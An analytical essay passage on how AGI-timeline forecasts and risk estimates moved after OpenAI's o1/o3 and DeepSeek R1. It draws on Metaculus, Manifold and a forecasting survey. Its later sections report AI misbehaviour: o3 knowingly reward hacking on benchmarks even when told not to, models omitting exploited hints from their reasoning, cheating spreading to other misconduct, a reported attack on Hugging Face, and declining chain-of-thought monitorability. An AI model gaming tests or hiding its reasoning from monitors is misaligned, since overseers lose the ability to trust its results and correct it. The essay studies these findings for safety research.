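| Weakly general AI | 1,554 | 21 Dec 2024 | Sept 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 |
| Weakly general AI | 1,581 | 30 Dec 2024 | Sept 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | May 2029 |
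| General AI | Not given | Unknown (listed beside the 1,523 copy) | Not given | 31 July 2032 | Not given |
| General AI | Not given | 15 Jan 2025 | 2027 | 25 July 2031 | 2041 |

The date of a search engine's copy of a page is only the latest possible date for its figures, because a search engine can keep serving an old version for months. For example, the copy with 1,516 forecasters dates from the autumn of 2025, but Metaculus had already counted 1,663 by July of that year. The number of people who have ever forecast on a question should only go up, so it is a better guide to the order of the copies than their dates are.

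Even the two dated copies of Metaculus' easier question have uncertain dates. The copy showing 1,554 forecasters also appears with the date 28 January 2025, and the one showing 1,581 also appears with 2 March. The table gives the earlier date for each because, if that date is right, the figure must already have existed by then.

Between the first copy and the fourth, the median for weakly general AI moved 13 months earlier. The lower quartile moved only about three months, but it was already so close to the present that it had little room to move. The upper quartile moved more than three years, from June 2032 to May 2029. Most of the change was therefore in the forecasts that had allowed for a long wait, which matters most for risk estimates with a deadline in the early 2030s.

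The harder question's median was 31 July 2032 when Metaculus listed it beside the copy with 1,523 forecasters, and 25 July 2031 in the copy of 15 January. An undated Metaculus copy with 1,421 forecasters has November 2031, which may or may not fall between the two. Its quartiles are 2027 and 2042, almost the same as January's, so there is no sign here of late dates losing ground as they did on the easier question. (By late February Metaculus had the median at April 2030, and by the summer both questions had moved later again.)

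### How much of the change was due to o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. If the copy with 1,554 forecasters dates from the following day, the median for weakly general AI had already fallen by ten months, from October 2027 to December 2026, within about a day of the announcement. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a rush of new forecasts could in principle have caused this drop overnight.

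The forecaster counts make that look unlikely. Thirty-one people had joined since the previous copy. An average of about 26 people joined each month in the five years after the question opened in January 2020. At that pace, 31 newcomers would take about five weeks to join, which would put the start of the fall around mid-November. This estimate is crude because famous announcements bring people in faster than usual, but it suggests the median was already falling before o3. People had been using o1-preview since September, and OpenAI released the finished o1 in early December.

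By the 30 December copy, another 27 people had joined and the median had moved two more months earlier. Those two months are the part of the fall most likely to be a response to o3. But if the January and March dates are right, the whole 13-month fall could have come after o3 was announced. The copies are therefore consistent with o3 having caused anything from almost none of the fall to all of it.

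A year is also a small movement for these questions. According to Manifold, when a user opened its market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025, the Metaculus median for the same event was 18 October 2025, a year earlier than in the last of the December copies. The median for the harder question had fluctuated between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, according to Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025). The week in which OpenAI announced o3 would probably be hard to pick out on an undated chart of that median.

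### What the two questions require

The new models were strong at mathematics and programming, but the Metaculus questions cover several other abilities. The easier question requires "a single unified software system", so a developer could not meet its four criteria with a separate program for each.

Only the SAT mathematics criterion has much to do with what o1 and o3 had shown, and o1 was already solving most of the problems in a much harder competition. The announcements included nothing directly relevant to playing *Montezuma's Revenge* or passing for human in conversation. A forecaster who expected one of those two criteria to be met last had little direct reason to change her date because of o3.

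The harder question has four requirements:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which, as Manifold's copy of the criteria explains, the participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text;
- general robotic skills;
- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge;
- 90% on the first attempt at the programming problems of a benchmark called APPS.

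Reasoning models bear directly on the last of these. They also help with the academic test, though GPT-4o already averaged 88.7% on it and needed little improvement. They may matter for the Turing test, because a judge with two hours can ask hard questions. Their connection to robotics is weak, so a forecaster who expected robotics to be the bottleneck could coherently have kept her AGI date even if o3's programming ability astonished her.

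The medians moved anyway. Forecasters may have taken o3 as a sign that AI was speeding up in general, including in areas where o3 had not yet shown any progress. Or they may have been answering the looser question of when something deserving the name AGI will exist, without thinking much about the detailed criteria. A forecaster's date alone does not show which of these beliefs was behind it.

### Manifold, and whether forecasters had seen it coming

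Kidd reports a similar movement on Manifold, where the headline year of *AGI When?* went from 2030 to 2029, though he adds that it had been fluctuating. This market uses another criterion, a high-quality adversarial Turing test with no programming exam and no robots.

The headline year is again a mean, not a median. One user noticed that the page showed 2031 while the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 at the latest. The last available year is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". Moving five percentage points of probability from 2049 to 2029 lowers the mean by 0.05 × 20 years, or one year. A shift in the headline year from 2030 to 2029 could therefore come from a small share of the money moving away from very late dates.

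Kidd also suggests that the platforms' forecasts moved so little because forecasters may already have allowed for models like o1 and o3, since chain-of-thought reasoning was not new, even combined with reinforcement learning. If they had, a small movement was the right response.

This is hard to check from the AGI dates themselves, because a median of 2032 doesn't show which inventions the forecasters were counting on. A record of the test scores people expected before o3 would help, and one survey collected those predictions.

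### A survey that o3 interrupted

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. People were then arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall, and the organisers wanted forecasts on record before 2025 began. Every question was optional, answers were private by default, and people who scored well had a chance of a place on a leaderboard.

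*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports survey answers from 421 respondents after filtering. Eli Lifland's risk figures by arrival date appeared earlier. The survey asked for eleven forecasts about the end of 2025: five benchmark scores, four of OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are, AI companies' revenue, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem. It also asked three background questions, about respondents' experience in AI, the date of human-level AI and the risk from it.

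OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo work. This unplanned split allows a comparison of what similar people expected with and without the news.

Epoch AI, in a joint analysis with the organisers after the year had ended, set the forecasts beside the outcomes:

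| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
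| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The medians in the table combine all responses, from both before and after o3.

Binksmith and colleagues chart the two groups, before and after o3, separately for all eleven forecasts. They describe the later forecasts as generally more bullish on RE-Bench and much higher on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median after o3 was about 10% above it.

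These must be percentage points, because a median 30% below in relative terms would have been about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues write that o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. The earlier group therefore expected roughly 11% at the end of 2025, and the later group roughly 51%.

The earlier group followed AI closely and mostly expected human-level AI soon, yet it did not foresee o3's result on mathematics, even when given an extra year. This counts against Kidd's suggestion, at least in its strong form. Forecasters might have broadly allowed for better reasoning when they chose an AGI date, but not for this much improvement this early. The Metaculus forecasters were different people, though, and may have been less surprised by the result.

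The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%, partly because twice as many people answered after o3 as before it. Forecasts made before o3 were centred about 30 points too low, and those made after it about 10 points too high.

Epoch AI's analyst thinks that he, like many respondents, overreacted slightly to o3. That seems fair for FrontierMath, though the later group's forecasts were still much closer to the outcome than the earlier group's. Part of the overreaction came from the 24% score respondents had been given, which was from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's highest later measurement for o3 was 18.7%. Binksmith and colleagues also note that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. Respondents who changed their forecasts a lot because of the 24% score may have been reasoning well from a number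 that was too high.

### Different people before and after

The two groups were made up of different people, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. AI Digest recruited respondents through its mailing list, its Twitter account and its staff's contacts. In the survey's last week, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* appealed for more respondents on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, and asked readers to pass the survey on to influential commentators. People who had just been impressed by o3 may also have been more likely than others to take the survey.

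Suppose, as a made-up example, that forum readers expect human-level AI in 2029 on average and newsletter readers expect it in 2033. If forum readers make up 30% of respondents before o3 and 60% after it, the average date moves from 2031.8 to 2030.6, even though nobody has changed their forecast. That shift of 1.2 years is about as large as the change in either Metaculus median.

Epoch AI notes that the organisers also updated the scores printed beside the questions several weeks after the survey opened. Some later respondents would have given higher forecasts because they started from a higher number. This may have misled them on SWE-bench Verified, where the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 allowed five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues decided not to count that score because the survey's question allowed only one attempt. The median forecast for that benchmark ended up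 seven points too high.

No likely change in the mix of respondents would raise the FrontierMath median from 11% to 51% within a few weeks. The obvious cause is that the best score on the benchmark had just risen from 2% to 24%. Smaller differences on the other questions are much harder to interpret.

The leaderboard is further weak evidence that the later group knew something useful. Kokotajlo, who forecast before o3, came 41st overall and 8th among the 138 people in the earlier group. So of the 40 people ahead of him, seven had forecast before o3 and 33 (82%) after it, though the later group made up only 67% of the leaderboard. The later respondents could simply have been better forecasters, but knowing o3's scores presumably helped.

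Surveying the same people before and after the announcement would have been a stronger design. Metaculus comes a little closer to this because many of its forecasters update their predictions, but its published median also includes newcomers' predictions.

### How the rest of 2025 turned out

The benchmark forecasts held up fairly well overall. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it wrote this when the best reported score was 66.3%. Against the corrected score of 72.6%, the median forecast was nearly 13 points too low. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1.

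Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the ranges contained it, close to the expected 80%. For company revenue, only 57.7% did. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The starting figure on the form, $4.7 billion, was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

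The four questions about OpenAI's danger ratings come closest to a forecast of risk. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for autonomy, which includes a model's ability to evade being shut down. Both ratings rose. The median chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reach "high" was only 30%, but that rating did reach "high". Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to people without expertise. The group worried about AI more than most, yet it underestimated this danger. The fourth question had no answer because OpenAI removed the category it asked about, persuasion.

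### The two answers that matter most

The survey's two background questions on dates and risk would be its most useful part for judging coherence. One asked for the year by which the respondent saw a 50% probability of "High Level Machine Intelligence", meaning machines able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked how likely it was that the overall impact of such machines would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run".

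Half of the respondents named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put their 50% date at 2047. Some of that gap is due to the definitions, since the researchers' definition covered every task and this survey's covered only cognitive tasks, though Epoch AI describes this survey's definition as seemingly including robotics. Much of the rest probably comes from who answered. About 73% of the respondents had worked on AI or studied it, most of them for five years or less, and Epoch AI considers the respondents' views fairly typical of people in AI safety. Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely negative outcome.

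The published results do not show whether these two answers changed after o3. Binksmith and colleagues split the responses to all eleven forecasts into before and after o3, but they give only one combined distribution for the date and one for the risk. Epoch AI's analysis and AI Futures Project's summary do not split these two answers either. The organisers could presumably do so, since they have already sorted the respondents for the other questions.

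Metaculus also hosted the survey's questions, but too few people answered them there to fill the gap. In one copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, four forecasters put high-level machine intelligence at January 2033, and three put the chance of an extremely negative outcome at 60%. In a later Metaculus copy, 29 forecasters put that chance at 59.6%.

Even if the organisers did publish the split, it might not reveal much about risk. The question takes the arrival of such machines for granted and sets no deadline, so on the rough figures discussed earlier, bringing the date forward by a year should raise the answer by only 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Now suppose that individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems reasonable when some people say 2% and others 90%. With 138 people in one group and 275 in the other, the standard error of the difference between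 their averages would be

$$30 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{138} + \tfrac{1}{275}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

If o3 had brought everyone's AGI dates forward by a year, and everyone had adjusted their risk estimates correctly, the change in those estimates would be no bigger than the noise. Only a jump of six points or more would stand out, and one that large would need another explanation, such as a change of mind about alignment or a different mix of respondents.

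Binksmith and colleagues also charted the correlations between answers to all the questions. Most of the indicators were positively correlated, so people who expected rapid progress on one measure tended to expect it on others. Epoch AI found that those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But correlations between people's answers cannot show whether anyone revised their forecasts coherently. If the people with early dates also gave high risks, they might have thought that early AI was more dangerous, or they might have belonged to a community where both opinions were common before o3 existed.

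Benchmark forecasts also don't follow from AGI dates. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland differ largely over how much one can infer from benchmarks about progress towards AGI. Two people could agree on every benchmark score for 2025 and still give AGI dates twenty years apart.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Their average forecasting score was slightly better, 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap that small would often arise by chance. The accuracy of the forecasts is therefore limited evidence that AI is roughly on track for 2030, which AI Futures Project calls the naive conclusion to draw from accurate respondents whose median date was 2030.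 If both groups expected much the same benchmark results, those results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave each group's dates about where they were.

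## What the models showed about danger, apart from AGI dates

Expecting AGI a year or two sooner justifies raising a risk estimate by only a few percentage points. Anyone who changed their estimate by much more than that after o1, o3 and R1 needed evidence about the danger itself. That evidence arrived over the next two years, and some of it suggested more danger and some less. It concerned whether people can read a model's reasoning, whether reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat, how much the models cost to run, and how many developers can build them.

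The forecaster from the four-way example would need strong evidence of this kind to change her risk estimate much. With early AGI at 60%, her total risk would be 42% if she were sure alignment was hard and 16% if she were sure it was tractable. Each ten percentage points of probability she moves from "tractable" to "hard" therefore add 2.6 points of risk. To add six points, she would have to raise her probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 73%. That would take evidence nearly three times as probable if alignment is hard as if it is tractable, and few single findings are that strong.

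### Reasoning that people can read

In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1's hidden chain of thought as good for safety because it would let developers "read the mind" of the model, assuming the text was faithful and legible. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A model that has learned to please its readers may instead write an acceptable-sounding justification for an answer it reached some other way, so OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought.

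In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, without refusing harmless prompts more often. OpenAI credited this to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, but did not explain how this was consistent with keeping policy training out of the chain of thought. Both findings were weak evidence of lower risk, because refusals mainly protect against people who misuse a model, and the announcement included no measurement of whether the chain of thought faithfully reflected the model's reasoning.

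R1 let outsiders measure this because DeepSeek did not hide the model's reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, first posted in January 2025, Chua and Evans gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they had another model judge whether the chain of thought described the cue as influencing the answer. R1's did so in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's V3, which was built on the same base model but without the reasoning training.

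R1's rate was higher with the professor cue than with some others. It was 34% when the cue was a long argument for one answer, 25% when a black square marked the right answers in a set of examples, and close to zero when the user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. Still, R1 and the two other reasoning models in the study generally did better than the older kind of model.

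Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, from the spring of 2025, used a similar design and became the best-known study of the question. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers inserted six types of hint into questions from two academic tests. Some hints were flattering or visual, some were in the question's metadata or in grading code, and some were presented as coming from unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Surprisingly, the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

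R1 was the same model in both studies but was given different hints, so its fall from 59% to 39% does not mean that it had become less honest. Someone who lowered their risk estimate in January because of the 59% and raised it in the spring because of the 39% would have been reacting mostly to the choice of questions. Chua and Evans showed that reasoning models were more open than their predecessors, and the Anthropic study showed that they were still far from fully open. A forecaster who had expected AGI to grow out of models like V3 therefore had some reason to lower her risk estimate, while one who had taken OpenAI's assumption of faithfulness for granted had reason to raise hers. The figure under 2% is the most worrying, because it concerns cheating for reward, which an overseer would especially want the text to reveal.

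Later work disputed how much the hint tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised a more practical objection in August 2025. Its report, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, found that models showed their reasoning when a task required them to write it out, with only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs.

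*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a rule might hold. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers for each fragment of text they write. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing something down and reading it again, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps must pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

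Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary language, since rewarding right answers doesn't require the model to reason in good English. Training the chain of thought to look acceptable might make it less truthful. A new architecture might also let a model do long reasoning without writing it down.

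For a while the evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce their monitorability. In March 2026, Young's preprint reported acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and found that training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. These rates depend a lot on how the answers are scored. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, a difference almost as large as the gap between Claude and R1 in the Anthropic study.

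On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it rated Astra as better aligned and said the monitoring results came largely from adversarial tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Astra's safety card, which describes the decrease as "substantial". Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had been one of Korbak's co-authors.

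Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the 2025 co-authors, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

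Readable reasoning was a modest reason to think alignment more tractable in early 2025, and a weaker one by late 2026. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned would be a reason for more optimism, but OpenAI is rating its own product, and a less readable model is harder for anyone else to check.

### Rewarding answers, and the cheating that followed

Before DeepSeek published its method, it was unclear whether developers had trained reasoning models by rewarding each good step, which researchers call process supervision, or only a correct final answer. Process supervision is appealing for safety because people can approve how a model works as well as the result. Rewarding only the outcome reinforces any method that gets the reward, including methods that nobody intended.

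R1 showed in January 2025 that rewarding outcomes was enough to produce strong reasoning. This training method may also have a safety benefit, because it may explain why R1 was relatively open about the cues that influenced its answers. Chua and Evans point out that developers had trained older chat models with reward models that score the whole response, including its reasoning. When they asked GPT-4o to act as such a reward model, it preferred responses that concealed a cue's influence over those that admitted it. They call this indirect evidence because they had no access to the reward models that companies use.

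Korbak and colleagues see the same trade-off. Supervising a model's reasoning steps might make it reason more safely and help on tasks where nobody can check the answer, but it might also make the written reasoning a worse guide to the model's actual reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites OpenAI research from March 2025 as evidence that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. A forecaster who learned that R1's trainers rewarded only outcomes therefore had reason to expect more cheating, but also to expect that overseers would see it.

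When OpenAI announced o1, it mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking", in which the model earned a high score by means its testers had not intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published on 5 June, gave the first widely discussed figures for o3. On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research engineering tasks of RE-Bench, or about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have prompted o3 to try it.

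Asking o3 to behave made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| What METR told o3 | Runs with cheating, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The result will help real medical research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

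With 20 runs per instruction, the standard error is about five percentage points for the rate of 19 out of 20 and nine or ten for the others, so no instruction clearly changed the rate from the 16 out of 20 seen with no added instruction. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it consistently answered that its conduct was fine. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, who had a financial incentive to score well.

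The models' awareness is the important part for a risk estimate. Software had exploited badly designed scores for years, and a forecaster could have hoped that this would stop once models understood what people wanted. If she relied on that hope, she needed to think again after June 2025. The other findings should have surprised her less, because many people who think alignment is tractable also expect reinforcement learning to produce some cheating. If she considered METR's results 1.5 times as probable if alignment is hard as if it is tractable, her probability of hard alignment would rise from 50% to 60%, and her total risk would rise by 2.6 percentage points.

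METR called the cheating relatively benign because it was easy to notice and human readers could recognise it in o3's chain of thought. It worried more about what the cheating implied for later systems. Training that rewards cheating may favour models that do not share their developers' aims. Cheating may also slow alignment research more than other AI research, because models that optimise scores would help more with work that can be scored. A company can measure whether a new design makes a model faster or more accurate, but it has no comparable score for whether the model is safe.

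By September 2026 the problem had become more serious, though the trend was not simple. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, nevertheless includes conflicting results. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third study found the opposite. METR recorded attempts to cheat in about 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of one set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, so often that METR did not consider the model's capability results robust.

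Two of the developments Rogero lists matter more than the rates. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to misbehave in other ways. This is evidence that cheating spreads to other conduct, which METR had only feared in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. That attack makes the description "relatively benign" hard to defend.

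Making the tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. Anthropic also had some success telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that if it cheated, it at least wasn't learning to disobey. But Rogero finds no remedy that has kept pace with the models' abilities.

### What early AGI would cost to run

The third piece of evidence pointed towards lower risk. In many frightening scenarios, a company trains the first AGI and then almost immediately runs an enormous number of copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. In February 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that reasoning models made such rapid deployment less likely.

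Ord argues that if developers reach a given ability by using 100 times as much computation on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and so run 10,000 copies instead of a million. (He later added that it may be more accurate to imagine the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly, which gives the same amount of work per day.) The price of each task may also rise by up to 100 times. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them, and governments time to see demonstrations, before the systems had changed society.

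Anyone reading about o3 in December 2024 could have made a version of this argument, since even its cheaper mode cost more per ARC-AGI puzzle than paying a person to solve one. Ord noted that OpenAI had demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

This should lower a forecaster's risk estimate more if she attributes more of the risk to a sudden mass deployment. Suppose our forecaster attributes a third of her 35% risk from early AGI to that scenario, and thinks high costs halve its probability. Her risk given early AGI falls to about 29%. With early AGI at 60%, her total risk falls by 3.5 points, slightly more than the three points she had added for the earlier date. The figures are invented, but a forecaster who found Ord convincing could coherently bring her AGI dates forward without raising her overall risk estimate.

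The relief might be brief, because computation gets cheaper. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold each year. If running costs fell at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in them would be reversed in a little over three years.

A developer can also use computation-heavy reasoning during training, which Ord thought might have very different effects. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in a similar way. The program's network could suggest moves without searching, but it played much better when it searched through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind had the searching version play games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves this version chose. The improved network made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process. If language models can improve in the same way, developers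 could use long, careful reasoning in training to produce a model that reaches similar answers directly, with less computation.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), an October revision of the essay, lists "shorter timelines to transformative AGI" as a possible result of using inference computation for training. It also warns that outsiders might know less about the best systems, because companies would use them internally. Inference computation could therefore make the arrival of AGI less sudden if companies use it for customers' tasks, and bring it closer if they use it for training.

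Running costs are also connected to how readable a model's reasoning is. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, and OpenAI called the extra cost a "monitorability tax". Long written reasoning had made o1 and o3 both expensive and comparatively easy to oversee. Developers who find ways for models to reason with less text may therefore remove two sources of reassurance, by making the models cheaper to run and harder to oversee. Fortune describes Astra's reported architecture as more efficient. If that is right, the cost argument was also weaker in September 2026 than when Ord first made it, although applying it to any particular job would still require comparing the system's running cost with a person's wage.

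### Who else could build one

R1's release in January 2025 mattered because it affected how many people could build or modify a reasoning model, and how closely they would compete. With more competitors, developers may be less willing to spend time on safety work, and some may do hardly any. A government would also find it harder to slow development at thirty companies than at three. The release provided little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

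*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of the model's reasoning first posted in April 2025, reports that R1 gave out harmful information more readily than V3. OpenAI, by contrast, found o1-preview safer than GPT-4o. Learning to reason apparently does not by itself make a model more or less willing to help with harm. Much depends on what else the developer teaches it, and with open weights, later users can undo that teaching.

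Ord at first thought that reasoning models made open weights less important, because whoever downloads a model has to pay for its long answers, and at scale those costs would exceed the cost of training it. In October 2025 he softened this to "somewhat" less important. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs very good answers to only a few questions, so they wouldn't face the costs of running a model at scale. Extra computation also lets more models give answers that good.

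It also complicates regulation. Several laws apply special rules to models whose training used more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets the line at $10^{25}$. Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing models:

$$\text{effective scale} = \log_{10}(\text{training computation}) + 0.7 \times \log_{10}(\text{increase in running computation})$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is well under the European threshold. If its user spends 10,000 times the usual computation on a question, the formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with $10^{27}$ operations. Ord adds that the gains from extra computation often level off before this point, but regulators can no longer assume that a small training run produces a weak system.

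It is less clear how much of the spread was due to R1. Chua and Evans tested reasoning models from Alibaba and Google as early as January 2025, so DeepSeek was not the only company to have followed OpenAI. By early 2026, Young could choose 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, including Baidu, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Young lists DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method for two of the 12, R1 and a model from Alibaba. R1's publication probably sped up a spread that was already under way. A forecaster who had expected competitors to catch up within a year had little reason to change her risk estimate.

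Open weights also helped alignment research. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, and much of what outsiders learned about chain-of-thought faithfulness in 2025 and 2026 came from R1 and other open models.

### What can be added to a change of dates

A forecaster can add evidence to her risk estimate freely if it tells her nothing about when AGI will arrive. Where a finding bears on both, she has to separate the part that works through the date. In order of when they became known, the main items sort like this:

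| Evidence | Known from | Effect on risk, apart from dates | Effect on AGI dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Sept 2024 | Lower, modestly | None |
| Better refusals in o1-preview | Sept 2024 | Lower, slightly, for misuse | None |
| High running costs | Dec 2024 | Lower, perhaps by a few points | Later under some definitions |
| Rewarding outcomes is enough | Jan 2025 | Unclear | Earlier |
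| R1's weights and method | Jan 2025 | Higher, mainly for misuse and competition | Earlier |
| Reasoning models admit more cues than older ones | Jan 2025 | Lower, slightly | None |
| Costly reasoning can train better models | Feb 2025, as an argument | Higher, if it reduces transparency | Earlier |
| Reasoning often omits what influenced it | Spring 2025 | Higher, modestly | None |
| o3 cheats knowingly | June 2025 | Higher, by a few points | None, or slightly later |
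| Astra is less monitorable | Sept 2026 | Higher, modestly | Earlier, if the architecture explains it |

Cheating could even be a reason for later dates, because some impressive scores turn out not to reflect real ability. Whether high running costs should also move the date depends on the definition of AGI. The AI Impacts survey asked when machines would do every task better *and more cheaply* than people, so a system that costs more than a worker does not yet count. A forecaster using that definition should already have moved her date later because of high costs, and would be counting them twice if she also lowered her conditional risk because of the delay. The Metaculus definitions do not include cost.

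Double counting is easiest with R1. Suppose our forecaster starts again from a 40% chance of early AGI and a total risk of 26%, then decides that R1's published method makes early AGI 50% likely. This change raises her total risk to 27.5%. If she also thinks that careless developers will now be among the first to build AGI, she might raise her risk given early AGI from 35% to 38%, for a total of 29%. But if she chose 38% because competition leaves less time to prepare, she has counted the lack of time twice, since it was already her reason for putting the risk at 35% given early AGI and only 20% given late AGI.

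The findings that don't bear on AGI dates are also not independent of one another. o3 cheats, and models rarely mention the hints they have learned to exploit. We would expect both from training that rewards only outcomes. Someone who already expected them for that reason should raise their risk estimate less for the second than for the first.

Whether a risk estimate from the winter of 2024–25 was reasonable depends on which of these findings were available at the time. Most of the evidence about alignment itself was then mildly encouraging, apart from a few reported instances of reward hacking by o1. R1's release was the main new reason for more concern, partly because it suggested AGI would come earlier. The Anthropic study and METR's figures for o3 came out in the spring and summer of 2025, too late to justify a large increase in risk estimates in January.

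## Researchers and company heads, December 2024 to March 2025

Hardly anyone who commented on the new models that winter gave both a timeline and a risk estimate from before and after the news and explained each change. Ryan Kidd and Daniel Kokotajlo at least said something about both timelines and risk.

### Ryan Kidd's condition

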